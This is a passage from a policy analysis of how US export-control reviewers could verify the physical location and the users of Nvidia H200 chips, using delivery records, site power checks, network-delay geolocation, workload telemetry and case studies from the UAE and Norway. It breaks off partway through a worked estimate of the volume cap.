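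Lenders had become nervous before the rule came out. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cited banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. Malaysia was then dealing with a smuggling investigation and possible new controls, so the figure does not measure the rule's effect.

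The Malaysian government's first response was to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that officials would notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements. Johari also asked the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data-centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysian operators need an answer about third-party services whether their tenants are American or Chinese.

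By December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection concerns the design of the exclusion, under which a British or Japanese operator in Johor must apply for a licence that its American competitor does not need, even if both serve the same customers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December Anwar called the matter worrying but under control for now, and left two ministers to assess the impact.

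## Establishing where the chips will physically run

To apply the location test, a reviewer has to trace chips from an invoice to a building, because exporters mainly keep records of sales.

It is easier to establish where chips will run if they have already been delivered. Most of the H200s in an applicant's American total have been, because American purchases largely levelled off after buyers moved to newer chips in early 2025, according to CNAS. The reviewer can ask for delivery and installation records for these chips. But if a British operator wants chips for a new site in Malaysia, for example, the reviewer has only plans as evidence.

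### One order, several addresses

Suppose a Seattle cloud company orders 8,000 H200s for a site in Dublin, and its Singapore office pays the invoice. Nvidia sends the chips to a manufacturer in Taiwan, which builds them into 1,000 servers and ships the servers to Ireland. The paperwork lists addresses in four countries, but the chips will run only in Ireland. The other three addresses could be the same if the servers were going to Ohio.

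Nvidia's accounts show how large these differences can be. The company used to break down its revenue by billing location. Its 2024 filing, republished by CapEdge, disclosed that most shipments linked to its Singapore revenue went to other places. Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)* puts Singapore billing at $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, although shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. So at least $21 billion of products billed to Singapore must have gone elsewhere.

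Nvidia later switched to the location of its customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years on that basis. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, gives the new figures. For the year to January 2025, the two methods compare as follows:

| Country | Revenue by billing location | Revenue by customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
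| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

A change in method alone raised the American share from 47 to 59 percent. Neither method measures where chips run, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location.

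In the year to January 2026, customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 69 percent of Nvidia's revenue. An applicant that multiplied its worldwide H200 sales by 69 percent would be using the headquarters test, which is a poor fit for the volume cap.

Sales to Taiwanese server makers complicate the figures further. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers "based in the United States and Europe". Nvidia doesn't separate the two regions, and a customer based in the United States may still install its servers abroad.

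The headquarters figures can also change sharply between quarters. Nvidia's quarterly report shows that the American share fell from 78 to 62 percent between the first and second quarters of the current financial year, while revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. The chips' destinations probably didn't change that much in three months. Nvidia classifies revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers, so more American buyers may have ordered through Taiwanese server makers.

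A customs record of a chip's arrival in the United States doesn't by itself show that the chip stayed there, because H200s bound for China pass through the country for testing.

### What each document proves

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) tells exporters about warning signs that a buyer might divert chips and about checks to run on customers. One warning sign is a buyer who gives no final delivery or installation address, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Another is a data centre that can't or won't confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips.

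According to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*, exporters are advised to ask the data centre for a written statement that the end user may operate at the site and that the site can run the type of server in question. They should also visit the site or use an independent certified auditor. These checks are only recommended, but a reviewer can reasonably ask an applicant for the results.

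A written statement from the data centre is only as reliable as the people who sign it. The reviewer should compare it with documents that other parties produced for their own purposes:

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consignee and end-user details in the application | Who will legally receive the chips, and whom officials should contact | The address may be an office |
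| Purchase order | Buyer, chip model, quantity and delivery date | The delivery address may be a server factory |
| Server maker's order and packing lists | Which chips went into which servers, and where the servers are going | The servers may go to a warehouse first |
| Site lease or title deed | The operator's right to use a building, and from when | Whether these chips will go there |
| Power contract | How many megawatts the site can draw, and from when | How much of that other equipment already uses |
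| Construction and commissioning records | Whether the building can take servers by the delivery date | Whose servers it will hold |
| Installation schedule | How many servers go into each hall, and when | It is a plan, usually written by a party that wants the licence |

The server maker's records are the most useful of these because they connect the chips to the site. If they list serial numbers, a reviewer can match a chip Nvidia sold to a server and then to a delivery receipt in Ohio or Dublin. The other documents show that a suitable site exists, but an operator could obtain all of them honestly and still send the servers elsewhere.

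Reviewers can often find problems that an address check would miss by comparing the delivery date with the date the site will be ready. If an operator wants 10,000 chips delivered in March but its building won't have power until November, the chips will spend eight months somewhere else. There may be an innocent reason, such as a supplier's fixed delivery slot, but the reviewer should still ask where the chips will be stored and who will have custody of them, or suggest that BIS approve deliveries in stages.

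Delays like this are common because a data centre needs land, electricity and a finished building (the "shell") before it can use chips. Nvidia describes securing these as a complex process that takes years. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will rent about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia expects the first of nine data centres there to enter service in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. The leases are good evidence of where OpenAI plans to run chips, but not of where chips delivered in 2026 are running.

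Chips stored in a US warehouse are a harder case. Suppose an American company takes delivery of 5,000 H200s in Ohio and stores them while it decides between sites in Texas and Norway. The chips have been shipped to a customer in the United States, but it isn't yet clear that they are "for end use in the United States". An applicant should leave them out of the American total until the customer commits to a domestic site, because BIS requires evidence for the total and a delivery receipt proves only that the chips reached a US customer.

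### Does the site have enough power?

A power check lets a reviewer test a claimed location without visiting it. An H200 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts (MW). The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, which bring an eight-chip server to about 10.2 kilowatts at full load. The estimate then runs as follows:

*10,000 chips ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers*

*1,250 servers × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 12.8 MW*

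*12.8 MW × 1.1 for networking and storage ≈ 14 MW*

*14 MW × 1.3 for cooling and electrical losses ≈ 18 MW*

The last two multipliers are assumptions. The 1.3 is the site's power usage effectiveness, its total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. An efficient site might achieve 1.15 and an older one in a hot climate 1.5, which would give a range of about 16 to 21 MW. Either way, the whole site needs more than twice the power of the chips alone.

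Suppose a site in Johor has contracted for 30 MW and its existing tenants use 20 MW. The remaining 10 MW would support about 5,500 H200s. If the applicant plans to install 10,000 there, it should explain where the other 4,500 will go or when the site will get more power.

Reviewers need to check whether a power figure covers the whole site or only its computing equipment, often called the "IT load". A site with 16 MW of IT load can run all 10,000 chips, but a site with a 16 MW grid connection probably can't. The 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio is IT load, so the whole campus will need more electricity than that.

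A small shortfall doesn't prove that a claim is false. Servers rarely all run at full load at once, and some operators deliberately install more than they could power at peak. These factors might explain a gap of 10 percent, but not a gap of 50 percent.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. A site with 200 MW to spare could run the chips, but that doesn't mean the chips are going there. An operator could also show the same 10 MW of spare capacity to three suppliers, each of which would honestly find it sufficient for its own order. BIS sees all three applications, so it can add up the chips claimed for each site, which no single supplier can do.

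BIS's guidance similarly recommends that exporters assess whether a data centre can operate servers containing advanced chips at "greater than 10 megawatts", according to A&O Shearman's summary. If that figure refers to the servers alone, it corresponds to about 7,800 H200s. The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold of about 760 H200s, whose servers draw about 1 MW. A reviewer who asked about power only at sites of 10 MW or more would therefore miss many sites large enough to need a licence for their Chinese customers.

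### What validated data centres must report

BIS created another source of site records in October 2024, when it extended its Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centres. Under *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an operator that BIS has approved in advance can receive chips and other equipment for its data centre without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme excludes countries under US arms embargo, including China.

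An operator applies by submitting the information BIS lists in supplement no. 8 to part 748 of the EAR. BIS promised to review this information against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Approved operators must meet requirements on record-keeping, reporting, official reviews and notifications. For a location test, the most useful information would be an inventory of the chips at each approved site, with serial numbers and delivery dates.

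An approved operator may move equipment within a country only to another of its own authorised sites, and it needs separate authorisation to reexport equipment to a third party. BIS therefore ties the authorisation to particular places as well as to a company, so there should be only a few places where a chip received under it can lawfully be.

It's unclear how much of the data centre programme is still in force. In January 2025, BIS used the same section of the EAR for the universal authorisation in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since repealed. A reviewer should check the current text of section 748.15 and supplement no. 7, where BIS lists approved end users. An operator's claim to be "validated" is not enough unless that list includes the site.

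VEU records would help mainly with sites abroad. A data centre in Virginia doesn't need an export authorisation to receive chips from an American supplier, so its operator has no reason to join the VEU programme. The records could therefore be used only to exclude certain chips from the American total.

### Locating a chip by network delay

Once a chip is running, its owner can offer technical evidence of where it is. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

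Light travels about 200 kilometres (km) per millisecond in optical fibre. The message has to go there and back, so:

*maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. But it could be in Johor, Kuala Lumpur or parts of Sumatra.

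The true distance is usually shorter than the maximum because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. If a chip is 300 km from the landmark but the cable is 450 km long and the equipment adds 2 milliseconds, the round trip takes 6.5 milliseconds and the calculated maximum is 650 km. Such errors make the possible area larger, but they don't put the chip outside it.

The owner of a chip in Shanghai can delay its replies to make it seem farther from Singapore, but can't make them arrive sooner than light could carry them. A strict reviewer should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links and some newer cables carry signals faster than ordinary fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip then puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out mainland China.

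The method can confirm that a chip is in the United States if the landmark server is far enough from the border. If a chip replies to a server in Dallas within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km if the signal travels through fibre, or 450 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Mexico is more than 500 km from Dallas, so the chip must be in the United States. With a landmark in Detroit, the method can't distinguish a chip in the city from one across the river in Windsor, Ontario. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, but near a border a reviewer still needs a delivery receipt or an inspection.

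A missing reply might mean the chip is in China, but the chip might also be switched off, broken or on a network its owner keeps disconnected for security. The method also fails if someone copies a chip's secret key and uses it in another device near the landmark.

The main limitation of network delay for licensing is that it can't establish a planned location, because a chip can't reply from a data centre until it is installed there. Before approval, delay measurements can support claims only about chips that are already running, such as those in the American total. For new exports, BIS could make these measurements a condition of the licence. CNAS suggested in January 2026 that BIS could require location verification for controlled chips.

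### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. According to CNAS, Nvidia has also reportedly developed technology that begins to make location checks possible.

Nvidia has been more confident about chip tracking in private than in public. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Democratic congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster cosponsors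 the bill that would impose them, so he has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible, but a demonstration on H100s makes his account plausible.

That bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

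Such a mechanism need not be electronic. A draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary several options:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by network delay through a trusted landmark server
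- other mechanisms that the Secretary chooses

The certification option would apply only if the company could show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A certification is still much weaker evidence than an audit or a timed reply, because the company vouches for itself. If the Secretary accepted such certifications, a Seattle company might never have to provide independent proof that its chips were in Dublin.

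Rehman, who notes that she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so operators could prepare for them. This is a good point, but unlike someone hiding contraband, an operator whose chips are missing has to produce something for the auditor to see. Advance warning would help it most if the auditor only counted servers, because checking serial numbers would make borrowed chips much less useful.

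Supporters argue that better tracking would allow more exports. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund presents location verification as a way for BIS to avoid choosing between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. Location verification may do that for sales to Malaysia, but it helps less with sales to China, where the H200s are supposed to be and the harder problem is who uses them.

The Chip Security Act is in the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI. On 9 December the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A reviewer should check the enacted text because negotiators may have changed the March wording.

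If the one-year deadline stays in the bill, Commerce might not require the mechanisms until late 2027. Even then, they would cover only chips abroad. The March version has no equivalent for a chip that an American company buys and installs in Texas, so the Act would not directly verify the American total in the volume cap. It could still expose a false entry if a chip counted in that total replied from Dublin.

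### How much evidence is enough

For chips already in use, a reviewer should accept a list of serial numbers, delivery receipts from a named American site and the operator's installation records, if the site has enough power for all the chips claimed there. A site visit or a timed exchange of signals with a landmark server well inside the border would strengthen the case. Invoices, customs entries, headquarters addresses and shares of revenue are not enough, even together, because they could all look the same if the chips were in Ireland.

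A reviewer can test the total with a random sample, since nobody can trace a million chips one by one. The reviewer should choose the sample, because an applicant could pick its best-documented sites. If 200 randomly chosen chips are all in the United States, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of the full list are elsewhere. On a list of one million, up to 15,000 chips could still be elsewhere, and wrongly counting them would raise the volume cap by 7,500.

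Before chips are delivered, a reviewer can establish only that the plan for them is credible. A signed server order for a named site, a lease already in force, and enough unused power by the delivery date would together usually be enough to accept the location. A lease for a building without power would be insufficient, as would a purchase order that gives only a server factory's address. The reviewer could then recommend licensing only as many chips as the site can run now and leave the rest for a later application.

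## Establishing who uses the capacity and for which workloads

The user test depends on who is using a chip, which a receipt for delivery to Norway doesn't show. Of the four supply conditions, the foundry clause is the easiest to read as covering Americans who rent chips abroad. A reviewer who suspects that an export would take manufacturing capacity from these renters needs to know who they are. Data centre operators hold most of the evidence, and they know some customers much better than others.

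### How operators sell capacity

The simplest arrangement is a lease of a whole site. In a colocation lease, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers. The reviewer has only one or two contracts to read, and listed companies often publish the main terms. But the tenant may rent its servers to someone else, in which case the reviewer needs that contract too.

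The operator of a reserved cluster owns the servers and sets aside a fixed number of chips for one customer, which normally pays whether or not it uses them. The operator has usually checked the customer's credit and ownership. Outsiders learn the customer's name only if one of the parties announces the deal or an official asks.

On-demand customers rent chips by the hour, sometimes with little more than an account and a payment card. A large provider has thousands of these customers, so a reviewer has to work with totals by country. Those totals can mislead because several accounts may belong to one customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a single actor may be coordinating what look like separate customers' workloads. A Chinese company could similarly use seemingly separate accounts to hide that it has passed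 the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

Finally, an AI company can sell access to a model. Its customers send requests through a website or programming interface without choosing a chip, and one chip often handles requests from many customers at once. The data centre operator knows which AI company rents the servers, but only the AI company knows who sends the requests.

| Form of sale | Usual length | Whom the operator knows | Who may stay hidden |
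|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of a whole site | Ten years or more | The tenant | The tenant's customers |
| Reserved cluster | Months to years | The customer, and usually its owners | Anyone to whom the customer resells |
| On-demand rental | Hours to weeks | An account holder | The person or company behind the account |
| Model access | One request at a time | The AI company running the model | Everyone who sends requests |

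### Which workloads must be near their users

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. The chips must be close together because they constantly exchange results, but they can be far from the people who ordered the run. A laboratory in California can send its data to Norway and copy the finished model back, so it can train wherever it finds enough power.

Inference is a little less mobile because distance delays each reply. Oslo is about 6,000 km from New York, so a round trip through optical fibre takes at least 60 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. The delay matters more in a live voice conversation, or when a task needs many exchanges in sequence (20 of them would add at least 1.2 seconds). Laws and contracts often restrict location more than the delay does. For example, a German hospital might insist that its scans stay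 in Europe.

Internal research includes testing new model designs, generating training data and running AI agents on research tasks. It involves both training and inference, and it can run almost anywhere because no outside customer is waiting for a reply.

Ordinary cloud services, such as databases and websites, run mostly on conventional processors, so they are rarely the reason a site needs AI chips. Video processing and product recommendations are exceptions. Providers tend to put ordinary cloud services near their users because loading a single page can require many exchanges with the server.

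None of this reveals the user's nationality. A training run in Norway could be for a laboratory in San Francisco or a university in Bergen, and the chips would do the same work either way. An inference site there probably serves some Europeans, since a company with only American customers could have built closer to them, but such a company might also have chosen Norway for its cheap hydropower. Inference is harder to attribute because the company running the model and the people using it may be in different countries. It is also a large share of AI computing, and IFP cites an expectation that it will take up to two-thirds of the total in 2026.

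### Records that identify the user

The customer contract is the best place to start. It should give the parties' legal names, the number of chips and the dates. A reviewer should look closely at the terms on termination and at those on resale, since a customer that can sublet its chips may not be the one using them.

A signed contract is much better evidence of who will use the capacity than an announcement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (April 2026) reported that Microsoft would rent 30,000 additional Nvidia chips at a site in Narvik. The developers had marketed the site as part of OpenAI's Stargate project, but OpenAI never signed an agreement with the operator, Nscale. Microsoft and OpenAI are both American, so the user's nationality didn't change, but a European company could have taken the capacity just as easily.

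The billed company can also be in a different country from the people using the chips. If a Seattle company's Irish subsidiary rents a cluster in Norway for engineers in Texas, the bill goes to Ireland, but the ultimate parent and the users are in the United States. If a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary rents the cluster for engineers in Shenzhen, the bill goes to an American company, but the parent and the engineers are in China. A reviewer should ask for the names of the billing entity and the ultimate parent, and for the location of the people directing the work, which matters most for the user test.

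Customer-screening records are useful mainly for the identity and ownership details they contain. Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires screening only to keep out prohibited users, so customers from California and Brazil would both pass.

The list of remote users that the rule requires has the same limitation. A customer's absence from the list shows only that the customer has no declared link to China, Russia or the six other countries covered. BIS could still use the format to ask operators of offshore sites for a list covering all countries. Since the November 2026 rule, operators have needed to know how much computing power their Chinese customers can use, so many should already be sorting customers by parent company.

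Usage logs are the best evidence of past use. They typically record which account used which chips, when it started and stopped, and the network address used to log in. The address can mislead, because an engineer in Bangalore who connects through the company's private network may appear to be in Virginia. Logs also contain commercial secrets, so a reviewer could instead accept totals by country from an independent auditor who has compared the logs with contracts and payments.

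The applicant may not have any of these records. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and may have no right to see their customer lists. IFP suggests asking applicants where the chips would run, what workloads they would support and whether the site would serve "US end-users", even if it is abroad. It adds that BIS should consider whether missing answers weigh against approval.

That makes sense for the foundry clause, because the applicant benefits if offshore capacity looks foreign and so has little reason to search hard for American renters. A reviewer who gets no answer should ask the cloud company directly.

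### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

Cloud providers can often tell what kind of work a chip is doing from physical signals alone. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their software separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine chip models, including the H200, without access to the customer's data or model weights. At that rate, it would mislabel about 180 chips in a cluster of 10,000, but it would still be accurate enough to estimate how a site divides its work.

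It did worse when the researchers disguised training as something else. Against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

A provider can use these readings to monitor its customers because the customers don't control the machine. But the provider could falsify the readings or replay old ones, which makes them less useful to a government that doesn't trust the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around an H200's power cables. Using five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that their software had not seen before.

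Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their improved detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them, even when the disguise was new to it. For the fourth, which hides small model updates among ordinary requests, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 percent slower, so they would be expensive at scale. But the tests covered only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to a data centre to install the probes.

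*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's electrical current with the work its operator has declared. BIS would need something close to this check if it made a workload a licence condition. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a whole site's power draw, but it relies on simulated data, so it can't show how well the method works at a real site.

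These techniques could expose an operator that described a site as serving chatbot users when most of its chips were training models. They can't show who ordered the work, because a Chinese laboratory's workloads would produce much the same signals as an American one's. The categories are also too broad for applying the recommender exception in the November 2026 rule, since training a recommender system and training a language model both count as training.

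A provider may get a weak clue from the timing of its traffic. A chat service for Europeans would probably be busiest during the European day. However, operators often fill quiet hours with other jobs, and an American company might run its European service on the same chips as its research.

### Dividing a shared cluster

If Americans use only part of a site, the reviewer needs a way to calculate their share. The January 2026 rule doesn't provide one. There are three obvious measures:

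- **Reserved capacity:** the share of chips that operators have set aside for American customers.
- **Chip-hours used:** the share of actual running time that went to American customers. One chip working for one hour is one chip-hour.
- **Revenue:** the share of the site's income that came from American customers.

Suppose a cluster in Norway has 10,000 H200s. A Californian laboratory reserves 6,000 but is between training runs and uses them only half the time. A German manufacturer reserves 2,000, and European businesses rent the other 2,000 on demand. Reserved chips cost $2 an hour whether or not the customer uses them. On-demand chips cost $4, which is about the median price IFP gives for an H200 at the end of 2025. Over a 30-day month, the figures are:

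| Customer | Chips | Time in use | Chip-hours used | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian laboratory | 6,000 | 50% | 2,160,000 | $8.64 million |
| German manufacturer | 2,000 | 90% | 1,296,000 | $2.88 million |
| European businesses | 2,000 | 75% | 1,080,000 | $4.32 million |
| Total | 10,000 | | 4,536,000 | $15.84 million |

The American share depends on the measure:

*Reserved capacity: 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 60 percent*

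*Chip-hours used: 2,160,000 ÷ 4,536,000 ≈ 48 percent*

*Revenue: $8.64 million ÷ $15.84 million ≈ 55 percent*

The site is mostly American by two of these measures and mostly foreign by the other. An applicant could choose whichever measure favored its application unless BIS required the same one for every site.

Revenue is the worst choice because it changes with prices. If the laboratory had negotiated a price of $1.50, the American share of revenue would have fallen to 47 percent even though nobody's use of the chips had changed. Revenue can also include payments for storage, software and technical support.

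For the foundry clause, reserved capacity is the best starting point. The laboratory's idle chips are still unavailable to anyone else, and it can start using them whenever it likes. Reservations also exist before a site opens, when there are no logs to examine. The on-demand chips have no reservations, so the reviewer should divide them by chip-hours:

*American chips = chips reserved by Americans + on-demand chips × American share of on-demand chip-hours*

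In the example, this gives 6,000 chips. If Americans had used a third of the on-demand chip-hours, it would give about 6,670.

This method needs a safeguard against counting reserved capacity that the customer doesn't use. If the laboratory lets the operator resell its idle hours and Europeans buy all of them, the reviewer should credit the laboratory with only 3,000 chips. A reservation that nobody uses for several months also needs an explanation.

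A single month of data may be misleading because a customer could be between projects, so a year of data is better if the site has been open that long. If the site contains several kinds of chip, the reviewer should weight the hours used on each kind by its TPP, since an hour on a newer chip can provide several times as much computing as an hour on an old one.

When customers access a model, they share chips, so the operator can't assign whole chips to each customer. The AI company could instead split its capacity among countries in proportion to the text it processes for each, giving more weight to text processed by larger models, which need more computing per word.

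### Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates

In November 2025, Microsoft published unusually detailed figures for its AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as newer GB300 chips.

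Microsoft's figures measure computing power in A100 equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. Fortune (2025) mistakenly reported the first figure as a count of more than 21,000 Nvidia chips. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, roughly a third of an H200's. If Microsoft used TPP to calculate its equivalents, the first group matches about 6,800 H200s and the second about 19,000.

Microsoft uses the chips to provide access to its own AI models and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. The chips also support Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and applications from local and international companies. Microsoft works with G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, to serve consumers and public and private organisations across the country.

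The chips pass the headquarters test because Microsoft owns the data centres, but they fail the location test. Most of them probably fail the user test too, since Microsoft describes its customers mainly as the UAE's people and institutions. Running American models on the chips doesn't change this, because a bank in Abu Dhabi that uses an OpenAI model still isn't a US user.

Local demand seems to have been strong. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE before the new licences arrived, according to its president, Brad Smith. This makes it less likely that much of the capacity was free for American customers, though Microsoft hasn't published a breakdown by country.

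Companies may hold better, unpublished evidence. Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that covers customer screening, export controls and physical security. A reviewer could ask for the screening records and chip-hours by customer country instead of relying on a company's description of its own investment.

### A Norwegian site rented for Anthropic

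Several companies can stand between a data centre and its user, as a site in Tydal, Norway, shows. Its owner, the Singapore-based company Bitdeer (2026), announced in August that it had leased 121 megawatts of computing capacity for 16 years to a subsidiary of Volta, a new company that builds and runs AI data centres. Dell is the technology provider, and Volta's customer is "a leading AI lab", which Bitdeer didn't name.

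In *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, Stanciuc (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, which agreed to pay Volta $10 billion for six years of computing capacity. So Anthropic is the remote user, but it isn't a party to Bitdeer's lease.

Outsiders needed about two months to work out who the customer was. Bitdeer's first announcement, on 29 June, named neither Volta nor Anthropic, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. On 4 August the site's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, said the customer was an American AI laboratory but the contract barred him from naming it, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). The next day, Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, could say only that the customer was probably Anthropic. A reviewer with the power to ask for the contracts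 could have settled the question immediately.

The site fails the location test and, if Anthropic counts as the user, passes the user test. The headquarters test is harder to apply because press reports differ on where Volta is based. Digi.no, citing Volta's website, puts the company's head office in Singapore, while Stanciuc reports that Volta operates from London, Palo Alto and New York. Volta's company registration and ownership records should resolve this.

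Only part of the campus should be counted as Anthropic's. The leased capacity needs about 133 of the campus's 180 megawatts. Bitdeer plans to use the other 47, or 26 percent of the site's power, for its own cloud business, whose customers could come from anywhere.

Anthropic's contract lasts six years, but Volta can't leave the lease without a fee until year ten. Unless Anthropic renews, Volta will need another customer for at least four years. Evidence of American use at Tydal therefore covers six years at most. It also concerns future use, since Bitdeer planned to open the first half of the site on 31 December 2026 and the second three months later. Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) described the site as still under construction in October.

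Anthropic will also rent capacity in West Virginia from Nscale, a London company, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (2026). Although the operator is British, the site passes both the location test and the user test.

### American companies that serve foreign customers

Tydal's chairman expects the American laboratory to supply AI services from the site to Europe, including many customers in Norway. Digi.no reports that the site has leased optical fibre running in many directions to carry the traffic. An American renter may therefore use the capacity to serve mostly European users.

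BIS's list of remote users goes no further than customers who rent infrastructure, which gives some support for counting the American company as the user. Stopping at the renter is also practical. If the reviewer looks past the laboratory to a Norwegian bank that uses its model, the bank may have American customers, and the reviewer would have no obvious place to stop.

But under this approach, the answer depends on how the service is sold. If Microsoft rents chips in Abu Dhabi to a local bank that runs its own model, the bank is the user. If Microsoft runs the model and the bank sends it requests, Microsoft is the user, even though the bank gets the same service from the same chips. IFP's question about whether a site serves "US end-users" would avoid this result because it is about the people receiving the service.

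A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the American company could switch the chips to its own work. A laboratory that serves Europeans by day can use the same chips for research at night, or stop the European service and train a model. Losing those chips would reduce what the company can do, so they should count under the foundry clause. If a contract or licence condition commits the chips to foreign customers, the company can't switch them to its own work, and they should not count.

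Suppose a San Francisco laboratory rents 10,000 chips in Norway and has promised to keep 4,000 of them for European hospitals. It runs a chat service on the rest, and 10 percent of that service's use comes from the United States. Under the compromise, 6,000 of the chips count as American. A reviewer who considered only service to people in the United States would count 600.

BIS hasn't endorsed either approach, and the choice between them could change a decision about diverted manufacturing capacity. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the contracts that commit capacity to particular customers and the breakdown of use by country. If the outcome depends on which approach is used, the recommendation should show both totals.

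## Working through an application with numbers

Suppose Nvidia applies in December 2026 to export 280,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen. The application is imaginary, since Nvidia has stopped these sales, but AsiaOne reported that the company did not say whether the halt was permanent. The example rests on three assumptions:

- Nvidia has 300,000 H200s in stock in the United States and would fill the whole order from them.
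- It has already exported 600,000 H200s to China, including Hong Kong.
- American companies have ordered 30,000 H200s that Nvidia has not yet delivered.

### Three estimates of the volume cap

To calculate the cap, a reviewer needs to know how many H200s Nvidia has sold and what share went to American end use. Nvidia publishes neither figure, so three think tanks have estimated them.

CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and the H200. Because the H200 reached the market only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS puts its share at two million. It then assumes that 85 percent of those went to the United States:

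*2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000*

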